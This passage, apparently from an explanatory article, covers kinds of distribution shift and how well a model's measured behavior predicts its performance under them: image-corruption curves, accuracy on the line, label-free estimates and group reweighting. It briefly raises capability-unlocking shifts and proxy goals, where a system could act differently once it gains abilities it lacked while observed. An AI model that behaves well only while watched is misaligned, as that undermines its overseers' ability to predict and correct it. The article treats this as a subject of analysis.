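# Which kinds of distribution shift behavioral extrapolation survives and which defeat it

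## Predicting a trained system from its behavior, and the ways its conditions can change

A trained system is a program that learns its behavior from examples or rewards instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Image classifiers, translation programs, game-playing agents and chatbots are examples. Training adjusts the numbers inside the system, often billions of them, until its outputs score well on the training material. Hardly anyone can work out from those numbers what the system will do next. So people watch how it behaves for a while and expect the pattern to continue, as they do with animals and new colleagues.

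Behavioral extrapolation means predicting how a system will behave in new conditions from how it has been observed to behave, without examining its internal workings. Developers rely on it whenever they test a system and then release it, because the conditions of use never exactly match those of the test.

How well behavioral extrapolation works depends on what changed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. It was right 70% of the time there and 61% in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the people the model already found hard to predict, or the same sort of person may have a different chance of having a job there. Either explanation could account for the nine-point drop, but they lead to different forecasts for the next state.

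### Distributions and support

Statisticians treat the training data as a sample from the training distribution, which gives the probability of each situation turning up in training. New cases from the same distribution are in-distribution (ID), and cases from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD). Most of machine learning starts from the assumption that test cases are ID. A researcher can easily ensure this in a laboratory by shuffling the data and holding some back for the test, but it is much harder outside one. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) mentions recommendation systems that learn from users in the United States and then serve other countries, and image recognizers that learn from photographs and are then given paintings.

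An OOD case can still resemble cases from training. The support of a distribution is the set of situations that occur in it with more than zero probability. Suppose a classifier learned from 95 daytime photographs for every 5 taken at night, and now works only at night. Its conditions are OOD but inside the support of the training distribution, and its record contains some night photographs on which to base a forecast. If the training data had included no night photographs, the new conditions would lie outside the support, and any forecast would have to assume that the old pattern continues.

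In practice the edge of the support is hard to locate, because almost no photograph or sentence appears twice. Cai and colleagues handle this by training a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones. They treat the cases it cannot confidently place as common to both distributions.

Agents act step after step and change their own surroundings, so it helps to think of a distribution as the rule that generates the data. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of obstacles that move one cell at every step. The scene keeps changing, but the distribution stays the same because the rule does. The distribution shifts if the obstacles start moving two cells at a time.

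### The kinds of shift

Write X for the input and Y for the right answer. The probability of meeting a given pair splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X)

P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y | X) is how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input. Most of the standard terms for distribution shift describe which of these two factors changes.

In a **covariate shift**, P(X) changes to another distribution Q(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the example of a translation system trained mostly on news articles that must now translate social media comments. The sentences look different, but what counts as a correct translation of any given sentence has not changed. If such a shift can be increased in steps, as with blur in an image or fog on a road, it is a graded shift.

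In a **subpopulation shift**, the groups in the data stay the same but their proportions change. The training distribution is a mixture, α₁P₁ + … + αₖPₖ, where each P is the distribution of one group and each α is that group's share. The new distribution has the same P's with new shares β₁ to βₖ. For example, a spelling checker might be trained on text that is 90% American English and 10% British, then used in a London office where most of the text is British.

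**Concept shift**, also written as Y|X-shift, changes P(Y | X) to Q(Y | X) while the inputs stay the same, so the same question now has a different right answer. For example, two professional translators who follow different conventions will produce different reference translations of the same sentence, and a system trained on one translator's work will score lower against the other's.

A **spurious correlation** is a cue that goes with the right answer in training but need not do so elsewhere. A well-known case comes from datasets for judging whether one sentence contradicts another. The workers who wrote the contradicting sentences often just added "not" or "never", so negation words became a sign of contradiction. Models trained on this data do badly on sentences that contain a negation but contradict nothing. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) expresses the idea as a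 ratio. Let a be the cue and c the features that determine the answer y. In training, P(a | y, c) / P(a | c) is far above 1, so the cue and the answer go together even after c is known. In the new conditions the ratio is 1, and the cue gives no information about the answer beyond what c gives.

None of these formulas accounts for what the system is able to do. A **capability-unlocking shift** is a change after which the system can do something it could not do while people were observing it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an everyday example in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance.

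A system can gain new abilities from its environment or from its own learning. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the word "affordances" for resources and opportunities in the environment that let a system affect the world. A coding assistant that receives a password gains an affordance, but its skills don't change. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues that an AI doing new science has to learn new facts and skills, so its capabilities change as it works.

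Wibowo and colleagues give a longer list for agents, with five components that can change: the starting state, the way the state produces observations, the machinery that turns the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) into actions, the way the world responds to an action, and the reward. The coding assistant's password counts as a change in the world's response, since a command that used to fail now works. Growth through learning is not on the list, because their definition of a shift excludes updates to the agent's own parameters. That exclusion is reasonable for testing how robust a policy is, but it means a system could pass a test on all five components and still gain a new skill the next month.

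### What people extrapolate

Three rather different activities go under the heading of extending a pattern.

One way to predict a trained system's behavior is to track how its score changes as a condition gets worse. For example, someone could test a self-driving car on straight roads and gentle bends, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to predict how the car will perform on a mountain pass. This method requires testing the same system at several levels of the same condition.

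Another method is to compare the ID and OOD scores of many systems. If the scores fall along a line when plotted against each other, a pattern known as accuracy on the line, a new system's ID score can be used to forecast its OOD score. The pattern describes a population of models, and it can hold without showing which images a given model will get wrong.

People also predict what a system will do by attributing a goal to it and asking what something with that goal would do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people understand other systems in this way. In the paper's example, a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold brings a shortage of food, and this description helps us guess how bears will act as the climate changes, whatever goes on in the bear's head. Goal attribution is the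 most ambitious of these methods because it can yield a forecast for a situation unlike any in the record. It is also easy to get wrong, because past behavior only partly determines what an agent will do in a new environment. Bellot and colleagues show that this is true even of a competent agent that always picks the action it believes is best. The goal may also be uncertain, if a proxy goal would have earned the same reward in training.

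Evidence for one of these methods does not support the others. For example, a linear trend across 200 image classifiers is no reason to trust an explanation based on a chatbot's supposed goals.

### Conduct and correctness

"How will it do?" runs two questions together. One is what the system will output. The other is whether that output will be right.

If a model's parameters no longer change, its answer depends only on the input, so that answer stays the same when the right answer changes. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of questions about positions whose holders change. One of the models they tested, Llama-2-7B-Chat, has a training cutoff of September 2022. Asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, it answered "Wolf". Tom Wolf was governor at the cutoff, but Josh Shapiro had since taken over. Someone who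 had seen the model answer this question before could have predicted "Wolf", but would have been wrong to expect the model to keep getting such questions right. Across six models, methods that look for signs of uncertainty or inconsistency did about as well as chance at detecting facts that had changed.

The rule "same input, same answer" needs three qualifications. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so only the probability of each answer stays the same. The input includes everything the system receives, such as earlier messages and hidden instructions. The software must also run the same way. Wibowo and colleagues note that lower numerical precision, pruning (removing parts of a network to save computation) or different hardware can all change a policy's behavior while its learned parameters stay the same.

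They also describe a case in which conditions change but the agent's first observations look the same as before. The agent starts on the left side of a room 70% of the time, and its camera shows the true side. Then the odds change so that it starts on the left only 30% of the time, and someone mirrors the camera image. "Left" still appears in 70% of the first observations. A fixed policy will therefore open with the same moves in the same proportions as before, but they will be for the wrong side of the room. The mismatch shows only once the agent starts to move.

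Important properties of an output can also be predictable when its exact content is not. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that people often use generative systems because they want something original. Nobody can or needs to predict the wording of a marketing speech that a language model has yet to write, but whether the speech will follow the outline and avoid offensive content may be quite predictable.

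### What it takes for a forecast to survive

Behavioral extrapolation survives a shift when its forecast of the system's performance is accurate, even if that performance is poor. Suppose someone studies the employment model in West Virginia, forecasts that it will score 61% in Maryland, and it does. The extrapolation survived, even though the model scored nine points lower than in West Virginia. If the forecast had been 70%, give or take one point, and the model had scored 67%, the extrapolation would have failed, even though users might never notice such a small drop.

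The forecaster is allowed to know the new conditions but not to observe how the system behaves in them. The forecast also has to be narrow enough that it could be wrong, which rules out one like "somewhere between 0 and 100%."

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses six imaginary self-driving systems to show why the two standards differ. Each succeeds on 62.5% of trips overall. System A's success rate falls along a simple curve as the road gets more winding, and B's does the same as fog thickens. Predicting C's or D's success requires both variables. E and F fail in patches that fit no simple pattern. A passenger about to drive into foggy mountains can therefore get a useful prediction about A but very little about F. So a forecast can also hold for the average but fail for a single trip.

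In an extreme case, the correct answers to a yes-or-no task are swapped, and a model that scored 90% now scores 10%. No learning method could have guarded against this, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) makes the same point about arbitrary changes in the link between inputs and answers. A forecaster who knows about the swap can still predict the new score exactly, but one who doesn't will be off by 80 points, because nothing in the model's behavior would have indicated the change.

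### Real shifts are mixtures

The kinds of shift are cleaner on paper than in the world. Going from West Virginia to Maryland changes both who is in the data and how likely each of them is to have a job. Cai and colleagues separate these effects by comparing the model on the kinds of people who are common in both states. Write P for West Virginia, Q for Maryland and S for a distribution over the people they share. Let R_P(x) be the model's expected error on people of type x in West Virginia, and R_Q(x) the same in Maryland. The rise in error is then a sum of three parts:

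E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first term is error that arises because the shared types include more of the people for whom the model already predicted poorly in West Virginia. The second is concept shift, where the same types of people have different chances of having a job in the two states. The third is error on people who are common in Maryland but rare or absent in West Virginia. How to define S is partly a matter of choice, so the split between the first and third terms should not be given much weight.

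One change can be two kinds of shift at once. Waterbirds, a standard test set of bird pictures, has four groups: land birds and water birds, each on land and on water. In the training data, land birds on land make up 73% of the pictures and water birds on land only 1.2%, so a model can classify most of the pictures correctly from the background. Switching to equal numbers of each group is a subpopulation shift, because only the groups' shares change, but it also removes the link between background and bird. Yang and colleagues accordingly treat spurious correlation as one basic type of subpopulation shift. They use the term more broadly than most, including groups with no training data, which lie outside the support.

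Whether a shift counts as concept shift can also depend on how the input is described. The question "Who governs Pennsylvania?" has different right answers in 2022 and 2024, which is concept shift. If the question includes the year, the answer for each year stays the same and only the input changes. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, suspect that many concept shifts in tables of census and traffic data similarly come from missing variables. For example, an illness may be more common in one region because of habits that nobody recorded. If the data included those habits, the chance of illness given the full record might be the same in every region.

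Usage varies between authors as well. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "concept shift" for the appearance of classes absent from training, such as a new species in a set of animal photographs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) argues that existing theory leaves Y|X-shift ill-defined and proposes new definitions. It pairs each old input with a new one, choosing the pairs so that one distribution is moved onto the other with the least total movement, and compares the right answers within each pair.

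All of this is manageable when an experimenter made the change and knows what it was. Outside the laboratory, people often know only that a system's results are different, and Wibowo and colleagues list inferring which component changed as an open problem.

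## Graded changes in the inputs

Behavioral extrapolation is most likely to work when shifts are graded, because a tester can measure a system at several levels of shift and extend the curve. Researchers have measured many of these curves, mostly for image recognition systems.

### Damaging photographs in steps

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known test of this kind. It uses programs to damage the test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The 15 types of damage include noise (like the grain of a photograph taken in poor light), blur, weather such as snow or fog, and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression. Each type comes at five levels of severity, so every picture has 75 damaged versions. The networks under test are not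 supposed to have trained on any of them.

To score a network on one type of damage, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates over the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

Averaged over the 15 types of damage, ResNet-50's error rate was 76.7% of AlexNet's. On clean pictures, ResNet-50 got 23.9% wrong and AlexNet 43.5%. Subtracting each network's error on clean pictures first raises the average to 105%, so the damage added slightly more to ResNet-50's error than to AlexNet's. ResNet-50 did better on damaged pictures mainly because it did better on clean ones.

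A sum over five levels doesn't show how the error changes from one level to the next. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) reports the error at each level for a 26-layer network on CIFAR-10-C, a similar test made from tiny pictures in ten classes. The network got 8.9% of clean pictures wrong. With Gaussian noise, its error was 21.7% at level 1 and 31.7% at level 2. A straight line through the clean and level 1 errors would have forecast 34.5% for level 2, which is close. With glass blur, which imitates the view through a frosted window, the error rose to 44.0% at level 1 and then fell slightly to 42.6% at level 2, while the same method would have forecast 79.1%.

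Other curves are flat at first. *SwordBench* (2026) includes ImageNet-C results for CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. Gaussian noise visibly hurt CLIP only from level 3, and shot noise, a related kind of grain, only from level 4. The largest drop came at level 5, where the damage often hides the object completely. By contrast, *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023) reports that networks designed to resist damage had losses proportional to the severity level for Gaussian noise and blur.

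A level number is meaningful only in comparison with other levels of the same kind of damage. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) added six kinds of simulated camera fault to the standard ones and adjusted them so that each level reduced picture quality about as much as the matching level of ImageNet-C. At level 5, the new faults were still often harsher than the standard ones.

### Current models

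The networks in the original ImageNet-C paper are far behind today's. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) reports a similar test on 11 recent vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. The test applied 42 kinds of damage to the pictures, each at three strengths, plus seven on-or-off changes such as turning the picture upside down. The questions came from MMBench, which mostly tests what a model can see, and MMMU-Pro, which depends more on reasoning and subject knowledge.

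The table shows the average number of percentage points that three Qwen3-VL models lost on MMBench. The last column is a forecast for strong damage, made by extending a straight line through the mild and medium results.

| Damage | Mild | Medium | Strong | Straight-line forecast for strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging the picture | 2.31 | 13.05 | 28.65 | 23.79 |
| Elastic stretching | 0.78 | 6.02 | 25.32 | 11.26 |
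| Zoom blur | 0.55 | 4.65 | 10.94 | 8.75 |
| Pixelation | 0.16 | 0.35 | 6.06 | 0.54 |
| Shot noise | 0.55 | 2.19 | 5.12 | 3.83 |
| Glass blur | 6.96 | 5.59 | 4.10 | 4.22 |
| JPEG compression | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

The forecast is good for JPEG compression and fair for shot noise, but it predicts less than half of the loss from elastic stretching. Pixelation is the most worrying case, because the third reading can't be predicted from the first two.

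Glass blur again shows the opposite trend. One possible reason is that it shuffles neighboring pixels and smooths the result, so more smoothing may hide some of the shuffling.

The forecast also depends on how one measures severity. Plotting the straight line against the enlargement factors (1.5, 3 and 6) instead of the three labels gives a forecast loss of 34.5 points, which is too high instead of too low.

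Saxena and colleagues found that 30.2% of the curves on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro had a point where the loss in score shrank as the damage got stronger. They take these reversals to be real behavior because every run repeats exactly, but that seems too strong. They used 532 questions from MMMU-Pro, so one question moves a score by almost 0.2 points, and a different sample could easily reorder three nearly equal results. The models also depended less on the pictures in MMMU-Pro, where removing them lowered their scores by 11.9 points on average, compared with 46.7 on MMBench.

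Averages over many kinds of damage change much more smoothly than results for a single kind. On MMBench, mild damage removed 1.6% of the benefit of having a picture, medium damage 4.0% and strong damage 9.7%. A model's performance under a mixture of everyday faults is therefore easier to forecast than its performance under pixelation alone.

The averages still hide changes in individual answers. Under mild damage, 1.8% of MMBench answers went from right to wrong and 1.1% went from wrong to right, so the score fell by only 0.7 points while nearly 3% of the answers switched. In a study of 13 models, *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) found that mild damage sometimes raised accuracy, but the models' confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right. The effect would be smaller on ordinary questions, because they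 chose their 849 questions because damage tends to change the answers.

A curve measured on one model can also give wrong predictions for another. Strong shot noise lowered the score of Gemma 3, a Google model, by 12.9 points, more than twice the drop for the Qwen models. Some simple changes also have no mild version to extrapolate from. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 adjustable kinds of damage caused at full strength.

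### Forecasting a new model from older ones

Accuracy on the line lets researchers forecast a new model's score from the scores of older ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor methods to large neural networks. They tested each model on data like its training data and on shifted data, and plotted one accuracy against the other.

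They first converted the accuracies to the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy, written Φ⁻¹(accuracy), is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The conversion stretches out the top of the scale, where going from 98% to 99% is harder than going from 70% to 71%.

On this scale the points often fell almost exactly on a line. Miller and colleagues measured the fit with R², which is 1 when every point lies on the line. It was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a later collection meant to contain the same sort of pictures. It was 0.996 for a similar remake of ImageNet and 0.990 for CIFAR-10 pictures with fog added. It was 0.984 for satellite photographs, even though the test photographs came from later years and the score counted only the region where each model did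 worst. Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same sort, moved it along the line and rarely took it off.

Suppose the line has a slope of 0.7 and passes through the origin. A new model that scores 84.1% on familiar data has a probit of 1, so its forecast on the shifted data is a probit of 0.7, or 75.8%. A model that scores 97.7% on familiar data should get 91.9%. These forecast drops of about 8 and 6 points show that the line can predict large drops that differ between models.

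Miller and colleagues also reported failures. In Camelyon17, models detect tumors in tissue samples, and the shifted data come from a new hospital. Models that scored 95% at the familiar hospitals scored from 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. In a test with wildlife cameras at new locations, models trained from scratch gave an R² of only 0.536, and models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line. With Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, R² was 0.44.

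*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that noisy training data can make the line slope downwards, a case that belongs with misleading cues.

### Why there should be a line at all

Miller and colleagues offer a small mathematical model of the effect. Let the right answer y be +1 or −1 with equal chances. The input x is a list of d numbers, which follows a bell curve around μ if y is +1 and around −μ if y is −1, with spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies x by a list of weights θ, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total. A little algebra gives its accuracy:

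Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

The right-hand side is the strength of the signal that the classifier picks up, divided by the noise it picks up. Now change the conditions. Let the signal become αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and let the spread become γσ. The same formula gives the new accuracy:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term depends on how far the classifier's weights point along Δ. With thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so this term is nearly zero. With d = 100,000, β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1, it stays below about 0.004 in 95% of cases.

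The derivation assumes that the classifier is independent of the direction of the shift. The linear relationship can fail if an attacker studies the models before choosing Δ, or if the models are pretrained on other data that contain information about the shift.

Extrapolation also requires the noise to have the same pattern of variation as the pictures. Real pictures vary much more in some directions than in others. Plain Gaussian noise adds the same amount of variation in every direction, which overwhelms the directions in which the pictures vary little. Two classifiers with equal accuracy on clean pictures can then differ greatly in accuracy on noisy ones, depending on how much each relied on those directions. Miller and colleagues tested this explanation by matching the noise's pattern of variation to that of the pictures, and the R² between clean and noisy accuracy rose from 0.44 to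 0.93.

That is good evidence for one cause of failure but weaker evidence for the theoretical model as a whole, which covers only linear classifiers and Gaussian data. Miller and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why fog gives a neat line and plain noise does not. Their study is also dated, because it included only a few models with broad pretraining. Such models are now the norm, and they were the ones that sometimes departed from the line.

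### Forecasting a score without the right answers

Inputs from the new conditions are often plentiful but unlabeled. For example, a hospital may have a thousand new scans and no diagnoses yet. Several methods estimate a model's accuracy from its outputs on such inputs. This is a little easier than forecasting proper, because the forecaster can observe the model in the new conditions and lacks only the right answers.

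Garg and colleagues proposed one of the simplest methods, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), in 2022. It uses the model's confidence, such as the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer.

1. Run the model on labeled data of the familiar kind and note its accuracy, say 90%.
2. Find the confidence level that exactly 90% of those cases exceed, say 0.62.
3. Run the model on the unlabeled new data and count the cases above 0.62. If 78% of them are, the forecast is 78%.

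ATC requires low confidence to be about as closely associated with mistakes in the new conditions as it was in the old ones, but a confidence of 0.62 doesn't have to mean a 62% chance of being right. If a model makes its new mistakes with high confidence, the forecast of its accuracy will be too high.

A second method measures how often pairs of models give the same answer, which doesn't require knowing whether the answer is right. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) shows that where accuracy falls on a line, the rate of agreement between pairs of models does too, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

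1. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on familiar data and on the new data.
2. Convert these rates to probits and fit a line through them.
3. Take a model's known accuracy on familiar data and read its new accuracy off that line.

If the line has a slope of 0.7 and passes through zero, a model that scores 90% on familiar data should score about 81.5% on the new data. The method assumes that the two lines coincide, which nobody can check without labels. No label-free method can work on every shift, as a proof in the section on changes in the right answer shows.

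Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten label-free methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they tested whether each method could correctly rank the models from worst to best. They counted a method as effective if its rank correlation was above 0.7, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation. Ranking models is easier than forecasting their scores, because a method can overestimate every score by 20 points and still get the order right.

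| Dataset | What changed | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial damage | 0.951 | 0.991 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.970 | 0.932 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | A new round of collecting | 0.993 | 0.996 | 5 |
| ImageNet-C, level 5 | Artificial damage | 0.933 | 0.933 | 4 |
| FMoW | Year and region of satellite photographs | 0.964 | 0.859 | 4 |
| iWildCam | Location of wildlife cameras | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0 |
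| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | Water birds shown on land | 0.219 | 0.473 | 1 |
| CheXpert | Ill women, from a mixed set of patients | 0.052 | −0.530 | 1 |

ATC was effective on 19 of the 29 datasets and agreement on 20. Both did best on artificial damage and on some natural changes, such as new backgrounds. On Camelyon17, where Miller and colleagues had found no linear trend, agreement ranked the models in nearly reverse order. Both methods also failed on all three datasets that test the group on which models typically do worst.

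The strength of a shift seems to matter as well as its kind. Yu and colleagues tested a method that checks whether a model keeps its answer when a picture is slightly altered. The method got worse as the damage to the pictures increased across the five levels of ImageNet-C. Yet nearly every method worked on NICO++, where the pictures change a lot. They suggest this is because the new backgrounds change the inputs but hardly affect which answer is right. If so, performance may be easier to forecast under a large change of this kind than under a small change of another kind.

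### Where the curve gives way

Both the curves and the lines assume that a small change in conditions leads to a modest and fairly regular change in performance. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, tested this with handwritten digits. They added Gaussian noise in ten equal steps and trained small networks on clean digits and the first step only, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods designed to handle shifts. They then took the networks that did best at step 4 and tested them at higher noise levels.

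With ordinary training, the best small networks scored 77.8% at step 4, 47.7% at step 5 and 26.5% at step 6. Larger ResNet-50-type networks started higher but also fell fast, from 97.4% to 84.0% to 54.8%. Selecting the best networks at step 4 exaggerates the fall slightly, because some of them scored well there by chance, but chance can't account for a 30-point drop.

The ranking changed too. At step 4, small networks trained with a method called CAD scored 94.1%, and those trained with Mixup, which uses blends of pictures, scored 93.2%. At step 6, the Mixup networks scored 69.2% and the CAD networks 58.6%. Someone who used the test with moderate noise to choose a system for heavy noise would have picked the less accurate one.

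Some of this apparent cliff comes from measuring accuracy in percentages. In Miller and colleagues' mathematical model, a classifier that starts at 99.9% accuracy and loses a fifth of its original signal at each step drops to 99.2%, 96.4%, 88.5% and then 72.6%. The accuracy losses grow even though the signal shrinks by the same amount each time.

In probits, the ResNet-50 results are 1.94, 0.99 and 0.12, which is close to a straight line. Extending the first two results to step 6 gives a forecast of 52% in probits and 71% in percentages. The true figure is 54.8%. The individual networks behind that figure varied widely, so the probit forecast may be close partly by luck. Converting to probits hardly helps for the small networks, where the two forecasts are 19% and 18% and the true figure is 26.5%. Their accuracy had less room to fall, because guessing among ten digits gets 10% right.

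Li and colleagues suggest a further cause. Using a technique that highlights which parts of a picture influence the answer, they found that an ordinarily trained network relied on small local details of the digits, while a CAD network relied more on their overall shape. Both did very well on clean digits. Noise destroys the small details first, and once they stop being useful, a network that depends on them has little else to use. The level of damage at which this happens depends on the task and the kind of damage, so scores at milder levels may not predict it.

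Results under strong shifts do not always predict results under mild ones either. Li and colleagues also trained networks on a mix of clean and strongly rotated digits, and these networks sometimes did worse on slightly rotated digits than networks trained without any rotated digits. Adding the most heavily darkened photographs to a training set even lowered accuracy on clean photographs.

### Mild for whom?

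CLIP had the steepest early losses. Li and colleagues kept its internal features fixed and trained only a final layer to recognize clean digits. CLIP then did as well on clean digits as a network trained from scratch, but at the first step of noise, the ResNet-50 version fell more than 40 percentage points behind that network.

They suspect that such noise was rare in the pictures CLIP was trained on. The results for rotation, which is more common in ordinary pictures, support this. CLIP did only slightly worse than networks trained from scratch on mildly and moderately rotated digits, and much better on strongly rotated ones. But rarity can't be the full explanation, because in *SwordBench* CLIP coped with the first two levels of Gaussian noise on photographs. The noise does the most harm when the task is also unusual, and a noisy handwritten digit is less like a typical captioned picture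 than a noisy photograph of a dog is.

*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) applies the same reasoning in the other direction. Vision-language models are fairly robust to many common kinds of damage to their inputs, presumably because their very large training sets contain many examples of it.

This makes it hard to tell whether a change is small. The tester measures how far the new pictures are from the clean test pictures, but the model's performance depends on how far they are from everything it was trained on, which the tester usually can't see for a large pretrained model. A change that looks trivial to the tester may already put the pictures outside the support of the training data. Li and colleagues found that including a few noisy digits when training the final layer could make pretrained models much more robust, so once a tester has found the problem, fixing it doesn't always require retraining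 the whole model.

### How far to extend the curve

Engineers might use tests in lighter fog to predict how well a car's camera system will spot pedestrians in thick fog. Their forecast will be most reliable if the system hasn't changed since the tests, the fog differs only in thickness, and the tests included fog thick enough to clearly lower the score. They should convert the scores to probits before extending the curve, and measure fog by a physical quantity, such as how far a person can see, instead of by numbered levels.

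Even then, the results for digits and for vision-language models support a forecast only about one step beyond the last measurement, where a step is the gap between two tested levels. That forecast can easily be 10 points off. Two or three steps out, the engineers would be guessing. They can do better with an average over many kinds of bad weather. If they have unlabeled pictures from thick fog, ATC gives them a second estimate, and a large disagreement would be a good reason to get some of the pictures labeled.

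The engineers should be most careful if the score has barely moved, because a flat curve doesn't always mean the system is robust. The Qwen models were robust to JPEG compression, and their scores barely changed at any strength. But their scores under pixelation were just as flat until they dropped at the last step. Nobody could have told the two apart from the mild and medium results alone. The engineers would have to keep thickening the fog until the system starts to miss people, or until the fog is as thick as any the car will meet.

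## Changes in the mix of groups

When only the proportions of familiar groups change, a forecaster can calculate the system's new score by averaging its past scores on each group, weighted by the new proportions. The old record already contains every kind of case the system will meet, so the forecaster doesn't have to assume that a curve continues, as in a forecast for thicker fog.

### Reweighting the old results

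Let A₁ to Aₖ be a system's accuracy on each of k groups, and β₁ to βₖ the groups' shares in the new conditions. Then:

new accuracy = β₁A₁ + β₂A₂ + … + βₖAₖ

The formula is exact under two conditions. First, the forecaster must know the system's score on each group and the share of cases each group will make up. Second, the system must behave the same way within each group as before, which requires that neither the system nor the sort of cases in each group has changed. The formula works for any rate, such as how often a chatbot refuses requests.

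Suppose a company tests two spelling checkers, A and B, on a set of sentences, 90% of them American and 10% British. It then installs them in an office where half the text is British.

| | American sentences | British sentences | Old mix (90/10) | New mix (50/50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 77.5% |
| B | 90% | 80% | 89% | 85% |

Checker A is 2.5 points better than the other on the old mix and 7.5 points worse on the new one. The two tie when 20% of the text is British. Both checkers treat each sentence the same way in the new office as in the old one, but someone who had seen only the overall scores could not have predicted the reversal.

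Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) prove in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* that, with two groups, the change in error equals the change in one group's share times the gap between the groups' error rates. The British share rises by 40 points, so A loses 0.4 × 35 = 14 points and B loses 0.4 × 10 = 4.

With more groups, the same calculation gives a limit on how much the score can change, which is the total share that moves between groups times the gap between the best and worst group. This limit is useful when the new mix is uncertain. If at most a fifth of the text changes group, A's score can move by no more than 7 points. B has a smaller gap, so its score can move by no more than 2 points and is easier to forecast.

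### When a group changes inside

*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) tested reweighting on real data. One task was to classify photographs of faces as male or female. In the old data, 1% of the photographs were blurry, compared with 30% in the new data. A ResNet-50 network got 97.5% of sharp photographs right and about 91% of blurry ones, so the formula predicts a drop in accuracy from 97.4% to about 95.6%. The paper's forecasts were off by 0.16 points on average, whereas reusing the old score was off by 1.74 points.

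In a test on toxic online comments, forecasts were about as accurate with crude group labels as with human ones. Chen and colleagues sorted the comments by the people mentioned in them, first with human labels and then with word searches, such as "man" or "men" for comments about men. The forecast errors were 0.12 and 0.10 points.

A badly chosen grouping caused a much larger error in another task, where a model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Chen and colleagues grouped the sentence pairs by whether the second sentence reused only words from the first. Where it did, the second sentence failed to follow in just 1.7% of pairs from the main source of old data but in half of those in the new data. The forecast was off by 16.9 points because the makeup of this group had changed.

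Splitting the data further, by features such as negation, sentence structure and the model's uncertainty, cut the error to 5.9 points. Adding the output of a classifier trained to tell old pairs from new ones cut it to 0.6 points. That last step depended on Chen and colleagues having mixed 1% of the new pairs into the old data.

Bird pictures show the same problem. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rarest group of Waterbirds. One method that had been among the best on the original data saw its worst-group accuracy fall by about 34.7%. Defining a group like "water birds on land" therefore involves guessing which differences matter to the system, and a forecaster should check that guess by splitting the group and comparing the scores.

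### Rare groups

Checker A's 60% on British sentences is itself only an estimate. If the company tested 1,000 sentences, 100 of them were British. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a measured proportion p from n items, is:

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 4.9 percentage points

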